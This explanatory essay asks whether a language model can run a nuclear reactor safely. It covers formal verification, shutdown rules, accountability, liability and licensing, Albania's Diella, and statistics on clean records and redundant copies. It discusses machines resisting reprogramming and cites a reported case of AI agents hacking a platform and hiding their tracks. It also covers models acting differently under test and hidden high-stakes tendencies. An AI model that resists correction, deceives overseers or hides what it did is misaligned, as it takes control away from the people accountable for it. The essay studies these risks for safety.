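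In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University applied the method to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The prototype used 45 small neural networks, which, like language models, get their behaviour from training rather than written rules. Each network took in the distance, direction, heading and speeds of two aircraft and gave one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn was needed. One property they checked was that the network would never advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft was close, directly ahead and flying towards the drone.

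The possible positions and speeds are endless, so tests can only sample them. The proof relied on the fact that each of a network's 300 artificial neurons either passes its input on unchanged or, if the input is negative, outputs zero. For any given set of neurons passing their input on, the whole network reduces to simple linear arithmetic, and a computer can check whether any input in the range leads to the forbidden advice. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ such patterns, too many to check one at a time, so the researchers wrote a program that rules out large groups of them together. It proved the property for all 42 networks they tried it on. For another property, it found an input on which a network gave the wrong advice.

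Such a proof assumes that the sensors locate the other aircraft correctly, that the property captures what the engineers meant by safety, and that the onboard computer does exactly the arithmetic in the proof. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. For example, researchers have since shown that tiny rounding errors can make a network violate a property that a verification program had certified.

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and its input is text rather than a handful of measurements. Verification tools have improved a great deal. By 2025 they could handle some networks with millions of adjustable numbers, but mostly to prove narrow properties, such as that a slight change to a picture will not change the label a network gives it. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, which should make it much easier to verify ordinary programs such as the shutdown rule.

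The main problem with proving that a model has good motives is that nobody knows how to write that property down formally, so there is no theorem to prove yet. Making proofs easier to produce does not solve this. "Another aircraft is directly ahead" translates into a few inequalities, but no known formula distinguishes between a bribe and a bonus for safe operation, or between wanting to protect the town and wanting to look as if one does.

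Engineers could instead formally verify a fixed program that stands between the language model and the control rods and shuts the reactor down at a set limit, whatever the model outputs. That guarantee would hold even if the model had taken a bribe. It would not cover decisions such as whether to vent steam towards the town, where no fixed rule is adequate and the plant needs the model's judgement.

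### Refusing orders and accepting shutdown

Suppose the company, the regulator and the town have all examined and approved the machine. A year later, a manager orders it to ignore an alarm. When it refuses, the manager sends an engineer to retrain it.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that machines with this much power should reject illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and should also prevent illegal attempts to reprogram them. Refusing to overthrow a democracy does little good if the person who gave the order can retrain the machine until it agrees. The proposal would protect the public against a corrupt principal. Wiblin adds that if all of an army's equipment obeys the same general, the situation is extremely unstable.

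Microsoft has taken a different approach with its own models. In September 2026, Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the code would require models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways that people can understand, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. The code responds to the worry that an AI system will go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, cited a July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to cover their tracks. Microsoft planned to take public comments for six weeks and then train its models on the code. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026)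 reports that the draft is 37 pages long and will guide development from 2027.

A rule that the machine must accept shutdown lets somebody stop it if its motives are bad and the auditors missed this, or if its motives are good but it has misread the situation. But the same rule lets the corrupt manager stop it. A machine that resists reprogramming prevents the manager from changing it, but also prevents an honest engineer from correcting a fault. The engineer may be unable to tell whether the machine is defending the law or its own mistake, because it would behave the same way in both cases.

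The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because a machine can refuse an order without resisting shutdown. It could refuse to silence the alarm and still let people switch it off. This works fairly well at a reactor, which has a safe state. If switching the machine off also inserts the control rods and shuts down the reactor, a manager who wants to keep selling electricity gains nothing by doing it. Other roles have no safe state. A machine keeping a patient under anaesthetic cannot just stop, and an army of machines that switches off when told to can be defeated by anyone able to give the instruction.

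The manager could also shut the machine down, have it retrained and restart it. A machine that accepts correction would not prevent this, so the plant would need a safeguard outside the machine's control, such as a lock on its software that opens only when both the company and the regulator agree. Shulman similarly wants both a machine's original rules and any changes to them to need broad support. The lock protects against one corrupt manager without requiring the machine to judge who is acting lawfully, but it fails if the company and the regulator collude.

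Shulman's proposal also needs better checks than Microsoft's. He says it requires a solution to AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the motives people intend. Auditors would have to distinguish a machine that resists only illegal changes from one that resists any change. Until they can, a reactor operator that accepts shutdown is the safer choice. For an automated army the choice is harder, because the person most able to misuse it may also have the authority to switch it off.

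## The case for trusting only the people who answer for the machine

A machine that runs a reactor and accepts shutdown and retraining is only as safe as the people who can order them. Some writers conclude that residents should ask whether they can hold those people to account, rather than whether to trust the machine. On this view, a machine may still run the reactor, and inspectors should test it as they would a pump. Good test results justify relying on the machine, but trust should be placed in its makers, its owners and their regulator.

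### A category mistake

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used "category mistake" for the error of a visitor who tours Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. In her 2018 essay *AI & Global Governance: No One Should Trust AI*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson says that people who trust machines are similarly confused. She defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. She argues that AI is a set of techniques for building software, so only other software techniques could be its peers. Since those do not trust anything, she concludes that nobody can trust AI.

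The argument depends heavily on the word "peers". An infant is not a parent's peer, and Baier complained that philosophers had neglected trust between people of unequal power. Residents are hardly peers of the company that runs the reactor. The part about promises is stronger. A language model can write that it will report every alarm, but nobody can make it answer for that statement if it fails to do so.

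Bryson also argues that nobody should need to trust a machine, because people can know how likely it is to perform its task "and only that task", and can insist on engineering that lets them trace a failure to someone. To those who think machine learning is too complex for this, she replies that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries. Bank employees also learn and act on their own, and their brains are harder to inspect than any software, but auditors can work from records of who did what and why.

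She was writing before language models were in wide use, and the claim about knowing how a machine will perform holds up less well today than the comparison with banks. Engineers can know how a two-second shutdown rule will perform, but not how a language model will respond to an offer that no inspector thought to try. But a bank examiner can find out who approved a bad loan without knowing what anyone was thinking, and a regulator could find out who approved a bad machine in the same way.

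In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of trust. Interpersonal trust is trust in a friend whose intentions are known, and it rests on morals and reputation. Social trust is confidence in strangers, and it rests mainly on laws and on security technology that limits what they can do. An airline passenger, for example, knows nothing about the pilot's character but counts on the airline to provide a trained and rested pilot.

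By this account, the residents' trust in their human operator was social rather than personal. They relied on the licensing examiners and the shift rules, so replacing the operator with a machine doesn't end a personal relationship. This weakens the case for keeping a person whose motives can be judged, since the residents never judged the operator's motives. Schneier admits that social trust sacrifices flexibility, because a system that works for millions of strangers has to follow rules and ignore most of the context. An operator with two conflicting instructions needs that flexibility more than anything.

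Schneier mainly worries that people will mistake a service for a friend. They already do this with companies, and a machine that talks makes the mistake much easier, because people assume that anything that speaks like a person is like a person inside. But the company behind the machine has its own interests. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid the chatbot's owner, and Schneier calls such services "double agents". Control-room staff who had worked with a polite, helpful machine for two years could easily forget that a company that sells electricity had set its instructions.

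His remedy is to regulate the organisations that build and control AI. He wants laws on transparency and safety, penalties large enough to change a company's behaviour, and duties like those of doctors and lawyers, who must by law act in the client's interest. He also wants publicly built models that are accountable to voters as well as to the market. But he expects these laws to secure AI whose goals people understand, and they can do that only if somebody can find out what a model's goals are. Regulators also have to detect a machine's tendencies before they can punish the company for them, so his remedy depends on the kind of inspection that Shulman's rival auditors would carry out.

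Bryson returned to the subject in October 2026, when a South Korean journalist asked her how anyone could tell whether a president who consults a chatbot is still in control or merely endorsing its output. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, answers that this is a problem however powerful the person is. She argues that the more important someone's decisions are, the more that person needs to be "immersed in a network that holds that power to account". She admits that there is no simple way to monitor for good use.

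She advises checking a chatbot's sources. It may list some, but there is no reason to think its answer came from them, so somebody has to read them and check whether they agree with the answer, and an institution has to pay for that person's time. On hard questions she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. She also warns about espionage when a decision is sensitive. This advice suits a president with a week to decide, but an operator who asks a machine whether an alarm is false may have two minutes, so any checking has to happen before the shift begins.

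### What a machine cannot lose

The argument from punishment explains why it matters who answers for a failure. Gary Becker's economic model of crime, published in 1968, reduces deterrence to a comparison. Someone weighing a bribe will refuse it if

p × F > b

where p is the chance of getting caught, F is how bad the punishment would be for that person, and b is what the bribe is worth to them. If the bribe is $1 million and the chance of getting caught is one in five, the punishment has to be as bad as losing more than $5 million. Real people are less calculating than this, and many would refuse at any price, but prison sentences and fines exist largely for those who would not.

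F is zero for a machine. Bryson points out that legal deterrence depends on the suffering people feel when they lose status, liberty or property, and that nobody knows how to build an AI system that such losses would deter as they deter a person. A court could order a company to delete a model, but the order would deter only the company. So the law has to threaten people who have something to lose: the owner, the developer and their managers.

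A developer could try to give a model something like a fear of punishment by training it to avoid retraining or deletion. That would be a mistake in a control room, because a model trained to avoid correction has a reason to hide its errors.

Bryson opposes treating AI systems as legal persons because, she says, an AI with that status would be "the ultimate shell company". A shell company exists on paper and owns little or nothing. If the law allowed a machine to be the party responsible for an accident at a plant, the owner could blame the machine, and the victims would win their case against a defendant that has no money and that prison cannot deter.

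### After the accident

Courts act only after the harm, which is an obvious weakness of liability in safety-critical roles. Its defenders answer that a company that expects to pay for accidents will spend money on preventing them, which is true as long as the company could pay. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but a company worth $5 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $5 million a year but the company's expected loss by only $250,000, so a company that looked only at its own losses would not buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell.

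The Fukushima accident of 2011 is close to a real test of whether liability makes an operator careful. For half a century, Japanese law had made nuclear operators liable without limit and regardless of fault, but this had not led the Tokyo Electric Power Company to build a high enough sea wall. The cost of the accident was far beyond what the company could pay, and the government took a controlling stake in 2012 to keep it going. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives in March 2025. Three months later, the Tokyo High Court overturned a judgment that had ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen.

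It can also be hard to say who is responsible. If a control-room machine ignores an alarm, the cause may be documents that one firm collected, training that another designed, instructions that the plant wrote or an update that a contractor installed. Each party can say, perhaps truthfully, that its own part was reasonable. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because it seems unfair to blame makers for behaviour they could neither predict nor control.

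Bryson proposes reversing the burden of proof. Developers should record who wrote what code, when and why, which data and software libraries they used, and how they tested the result. They should then be liable for damage unless they can prove they took this care. A victim would not have to work out which engineer made the mistake, and a company could not plead ignorance of its own product. But a developer with perfect records may still produce a model with a dangerous tendency that no known test detects, and under this rule the developer would not be liable for the damage it caused.

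The international conventions on nuclear liability close the gap more bluntly by making the plant's operator solely liable, whoever was at fault, so victims always know whom to sue. The drawback is that suppliers are largely shielded from liability. If the same rule covered a control-room machine, the firm that trained it would have the least to lose from an accident, even though it knows the most about how the machine tends to behave.

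When a self-driving car kills someone, the criminal blame can fall on its test driver instead of the company. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Bryson, writing that year, praised the industry because after every fatality the world had learned within a week what the car perceived and why it acted as it did, and the companies had to answer for it. The Uber car's records did show how the software had misclassified the woman. But prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and the only criminal conviction was that of the test driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The charge had some basis, because the driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's weak safety culture, and Uber settled privately with the family. The researcher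 Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest a machine, who takes the blame despite having little control over the system.

### The person the law requires

Regulators can act before an accident, by deciding who may do the job and by taking away a licence when someone breaks a rule, even if nobody has been hurt. In this sense American nuclear law already applies Bryson's and Schneier's view. Under the standard rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), only a licensed person may work a power reactor's controls. Whenever the reactor is running, a licensed operator must be at the controls and a licensed senior operator must also be in the control room. Operators take an examination, pass a medical check and retrain throughout the licence's six-year term. The NRC can suspend or revoke the licence, and a wilful violation can be a crime.

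The same rules let staff depart from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency if this is needed immediately to protect the public and nothing the licence allows would be enough. At least one licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. So if the written procedures conflict over venting steam, a particular person decides and can be made to explain the decision afterwards.

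New reactor designs have begun to loosen this. On 30 March 2026 the NRC published new licensing rules, known as Part 53, which took effect on 29 April. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) calls them the first in decades. Companies may use them in place of the older rules. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that certain plants can now use "generally licensed reactor operators", who have less need of a site-specific operator licence. To qualify, a plant must be able to carry out its core safety functions without relying on people. *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* adds that the rule was written with smaller crews and remote operation in mind. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has said that a separate framework for very small reactors is coming, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils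 Part 53 final rule*.

A plant qualifies for Part 53's lighter rules because of how it is built, for instance because its core sheds heat without pumps. An ignored alarm at such a plant should harm nobody, so the regulator can worry less about the motives of whoever ignored it. The NRC has reduced the need for judgement at these plants without handing that judgement to a language model, though in practice Part 53 may turn out to be a step towards machine operators. Conventional reactors, where somebody still has to act, continue to have licensed human operators. Remote operation creates one new opening for a briber or a foreign intelligence service, because they could attack the connection to the plant.

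The European Union's AI Act takes a more general approach. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, which would probably cover a machine guarding a power reactor. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a machine guarding weapons.

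None of this is binding yet. The obligations for systems on that list were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI that is part of a product already under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

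Article 14 can require that a person be able to overrule the machine, but it cannot ensure that the person will notice when they should. The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do the oversight assigned to them. An overseer who has watched a machine answer alarms correctly for three years will probably not be checking very carefully on the night it fails. The overseer could then be blamed under the law, as in Tempe, but the residents would not be much safer.

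### The model as an insider

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a way for companies to use advanced AI models without trusting them. He argued that a company should treat such a model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

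In security work, an insider is someone who misuses authorised access. Companies guard against insiders by giving each employee only the access the job needs, logging what employees do and requiring a second approval for drastic actions. These measures don't depend on knowing what the employee wants. A plant could limit its machine in the same way, letting it lower the reactor's power but not raise it, and requiring a licensed operator to confirm before it silences an alarm. Such limits work before an accident, when liability is only a threat, and they work equally well whether the machine has a bad tendency or has misread a gauge.

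However, the usual programme also includes vetting employees and warning them that they may go to prison, and neither works on a machine, which has no past employers to telephone and can't be deterred by punishment. Companies therefore have to rely more on limiting access than they do with a human insider. But those limits conflict with the reason for installing a language model, which was to use its judgement in situations the rules didn't cover. The more a plant restricts the model, the closer it comes to paying extra for the fixed shutdown program it already has.

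A company can treat a model as an insider without repeating the category mistake, since it can plan for a compromised model without blaming it for anything. But the comparison puts the burden on the company that uses the model, because an employer usually answers for its own staff. A plant that bought its "insider" from Microsoft or a competitor would want the seller to answer for it too.

### Albania's AI minister

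In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as an incorruptible minister in charge of public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports his claims that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Albanians had reason to welcome that promise, because several former ministers were then in prison or on trial.

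Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped citizens obtain documents from the government's website. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which reports directly to Rama, developed it with Microsoft, according to a *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* article by Nicole Anliker. The president's decree on the new government made Rama himself responsible for Diella. That gave Diella a named human who answers for it, as Bryson would want, but the government did not explain who would oversee its work or how they would prevent tampering. One Facebook user quoted in the Tirana Times predicted that the stealing would continue but Diella would now get the blame.

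Three months later, AKSHI's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest on suspicion of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors accuse two businessmen of leading the group, and allege that it chose winners in advance and used threats and violence to make competitors drop their complaints. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million.

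The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published its own investigation in August 2026, which IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises. Prosecutors say that senior officials took kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen tenders. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

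No court has yet ruled on the accusations. As of mid-August, prosecutors had charged the director, the deputy and two owners of technology companies but had not indicted any of them. French police arrested one of the owners in July, and Albanian police arrested the other on 26 August. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeals court later reversed part of that. The former director has since been released from house arrest and must report to the prosecutors twice a month. She reported on 12 October 2026, when Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* described the investigation as continuing.

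Diella has had much less power than its title suggests. When Rama presented a new procurement system in 2026, he said that Diella would supervise the writing of technical specifications, the setting of price limits and the evaluation of bids, but that humans would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. The economy minister has spoken of bringing AI into procurement only by the autumn of the following year, according to the same agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. The affair is therefore not evidence of how Diella would respond to a bribe.

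Diella's own honesty might have mattered little. Suppose it had evaluated those 19 tenders perfectly. If the prosecutors are right, officials had already settled who would win, and frightened rivals had withdrawn their complaints. Diella would have compared whatever bids reached it and recommended the corrupt one, with a clean record of its reasoning. Similarly, a machine running a reactor could answer every alarm it receives and still let the core overheat, if a manager had raised the level at which the alarm sounds or had the sensor disconnected. People who control a machine might also build a concealed loyalty into it, but they may be able to get the result they want without one.

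The case is awkward for the accountability view as well. AKSHI had a named director with a reputation to lose, and it reported to the prime minister. If the allegations are true, this did not stop the scheme. The police were not clearly separate from it either, since the investigation also implicates a senior crime investigator in the Tirana force. Prosecutors eventually acted, which helps a great deal with corrupt contracts, because a court can seize a flat or a bank account and a ministry can rerun a tender. The harm to a town downwind of a reactor can't be reversed this way, so someone independent needs to check on the people who answer for a machine there before it is switched on.

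## What a record of good conduct can prove

The plant's owner might reply that the residents are asking for too much, because the operator has worked the panel for thirty years without a serious failure, or the machine has run at other plants without one. If a clean record could show that a decision-maker will always do the right thing, nobody would need to judge its motives, because it would be safe whatever they were. How much a record can show depends partly on arithmetic.

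### Counting clean trials

Suppose a machine mishandles one alarm in 10,000 on average, and that its response to one alarm doesn't affect its response to the next. It would get through 100 alarms without a failure 99 percent of the time, so 100 clean alarms tell an inspector almost nothing. In general, a decision-maker that fails at rate p gets through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below p, an inspector needs so many clean trials that a decision-maker failing at rate p would pass them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

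(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of that fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is very close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the inspector needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the machine fails once, the inspector needs about 47,000 trials in total.

The same rule works for hours. An operator who has worked 60,000 hours without a serious failure, or about thirty years full-time, has shown a failure rate below about 1 in 20,000 per hour. That limit is equivalent to one serious failure every ten years of full-time work, which is a poor guarantee for a reactor. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours would require 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous operation.

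Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to ask how likely a clean record is to continue. If an observer starts out knowing nothing, the chance of another t clean hours after t₀ clean hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The operator with 60,000 clean hours therefore has about a 97 percent chance of getting through the next 2,000, which is a year's work. The observer can be more confident only by starting with a stronger belief. To have even odds of a million clean hours after testing for only a thousand, the observer has to start with roughly that level of confidence. In the operator's case, that belief would have to come from something other than the record, such as evidence about the operator's motives.

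### What testing cannot reach

Civil aviation has long aimed for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Also in 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test software to this kind of standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

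Engineers usually repair faults as they find them, but common faults show up first, so each repair removes a rarer fault than the one before. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement in a program from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

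However, testers can pack centuries of service into a short test if a system rarely has to decide anything and they can run each decision quickly. This exception matters for a control room. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test took a tenth of a second, a system making ten decisions a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, whereas one making a decision a month would need 16 days. They add that each test usually takes longer for slower systems, and that someone has to determine whether each answer was right. Both warnings apply to a language model working through a simulated emergency.

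Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule above, 30,000 clean simulated emergencies would support that figure. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests practical. The doubt is now about whether the simulation is faithful and the scoring correct. Requirements have also risen. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail less often than once in 10 million demands, while the proposed design for a later British reactor called for one in a billion.

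### Waymo's record

Driverless cars seemed to face the same barrier. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a death just to show that the cars are no worse than people. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so a realistic test is longer. If the cars had a 20 percent lower death rate than people, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, for about 500 years, to have a good chance of showing that they are safer. The same test for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, needs only 161 million miles.

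Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had about 3 of these serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain.

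The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. It examined federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. IIHS could not calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors because companies do not have to report how far their cars drive.

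This is the best case for the plant's owner. Passengers can reasonably rely on these cars without any theory of the software's goals. The record is informative because crashes are common enough to count, because street hazards are much the same every day, and because the gap is so wide.

Waymo's record still has limits. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths. Its comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with little snow. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, whereas a machine in a control room would replace a licensed operator who is supposed to be sober and rested. Waymo also built up most of this record by carrying passengers on public roads, but a reactor's owner cannot measure a machine's accident rate by letting it have accidents.

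### When conditions change

A record is evidence about future conduct only if future conditions resemble those in which the record was made. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same software can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another. In July 2026 Waymo recalled cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. Millions of miles of safe driving on city streets could not have revealed this fault.

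The problem is worse for bribery, because only offers of money count as trials, and the operator's 60,000 hours may not include any. An inspector can offer bribes to copies of a machine, and 30,000 refusals with no acceptances would support an acceptance rate below 1 in 10,000, but only for offers like those the inspector thought of, and only if the machine behaves the same when it detects a test.

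Updates cause a related problem, because the record belongs to the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. America's telephone switches had reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until 15 January 1990, shortly after AT&T updated the software in its long-distance switches. That afternoon one switch restarted after a minor fault, and the messages it sent crashed its neighbours, which crashed others in turn. For about nine hours, roughly half of the calls on the network failed.

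A cautious inspector would therefore restart the count after every update, but this takes a lot of new data. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few for each, and it relies on separate tests to approve new releases. The developer's general reputation is a weak substitute for a fresh record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula by which an observer who starts out ignorant and sees a developer succeed n times in a row should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90 percent after eight good models.

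People change too, but without the new version number that usually marks a change in software. An operator who refused every bribe for twenty years may since have run up gambling debts.

### Waiting until it matters

Suppose that one operator in 100 would ignore an alarm for $10 million but not for any smaller sum, and that the other 99 would never ignore one. For thirty years, all of them answer every alarm and turn down every small bribe, and nobody offers them $10 million. Their records are identical, and the chance that a given operator would accept the $10 million is still 1 in 100. By Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other, and a clean record is equally likely from either kind of operator.

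The economist Joel Sobel analysed a deliberate version of this in 1985. In his model, someone receives information from a person who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy has a reason to be accurate on small matters, because a good reputation makes a lie on a large matter more valuable. A clean record raises confidence somewhat, since some enemies will lie early, but the enemies who remain are the most patient and will lie when it does the most harm.

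A decision-maker can fail this way without planning to. The operator may sincerely believe that no bribe would be enough, having never been offered $10 million. A machine could have a tendency that training never brought out because no training example involved stakes that high. In either case, more years of ordinary shifts will not show how the decision-maker would act at those stakes.

So a good record can replace knowledge of a decision-maker's motives in city driving, where dangerous situations come up every day, but not when the danger is a rare and tempting offer. To guard against such an offer, an employer has to find other evidence of the decision-maker's aims or limit what any one decision-maker can do. Littlewood and Strigini recommend the second approach for software, advising engineers to design the whole system so that no complex program has to be almost perfect, and to add separate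 safety mechanisms. Organisations that guard nuclear weapons have long limited what any one person can do in a similar way.

### Two officers or two copies

The US Air Force does not let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. Its two-person rule requires two authorised people, each able to recognise when the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, the switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both launch keys.

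Suppose each officer has a 1 percent chance of being corruptible. If the two are independent, the chance that both are corruptible is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the plant instead installs two copies of one model, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model would take a bribe. Either both copies would take it or neither would, so the chance that both would is 1 in 100, and the second copy gives no extra protection against bribery.

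Most real pairs lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the two, from 0 for independent officers to 1 for identical copies, then

chance that both are corruptible = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two decision-makers each have a 1 percent chance of failing, a correlation of only 0.1 between them raises the chance that both fail from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Human officers are not fully independent either, since they may share a grievance or conspire.

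The benefit also depends on which decisions need two people. A plant should let either officer shut down the reactor but require both to silence an alarm. If a shutdown required both officers, one corrupt officer could block it, and the chance that at least one of the two is corruptible is about 2 percent.

Copies have an advantage in building up a record because what one copy does is evidence about all of them. Together, 10,000 copies could accumulate 3 billion hours in about 34 years, whereas one human operator's clean career is little evidence about the operator at the next plant. But inspectors can pool the copies' hours only because the copies share the same tendencies, so an owner who relies on the pooled record cannot also count two copies as independent officers who check each other.

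The difference grows with the number of plants. If 100 plants each have an independent human operator with a 1 percent chance of being corruptible, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one operator is corruptible, but almost no chance that more than five are. If the plants instead use copies of one machine with the same 1 percent chance, there is a 99 percent chance that no copy is corruptible and a 1 percent chance that all 100 are. Residents near any one plant face the same risk either way, but a government might prefer human operators because a country can survive one accident more easily than a hundred at once.

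Engineers call the failure of several safeguards through one shared defect a common-cause failure, and Waymo's fleet has provided examples. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). The shared software also made the fault easier to contain. Every affected car had received an interim update by 20 April, whereas 3,791 human drivers would each have needed a warning and might have ignored it.

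A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a different kind of shared failure. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that stalled cars blocked traffic, and warns that hundreds could stop at once in an earthquake or a fire. One car waiting safely for an answer is a minor nuisance, but hundreds waiting at the same time can hold up an ambulance. Crash statistics would not show that delay, because they include a stationary car only if something hits it.

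### Different models

The plant could instead use two models from different developers. Engineers have tried the equivalent with ordinary software for decades, by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion.

In a 1980s experiment described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later experiments had the same result. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concludes that using different versions still improves reliability, though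 researchers disagree about how much.

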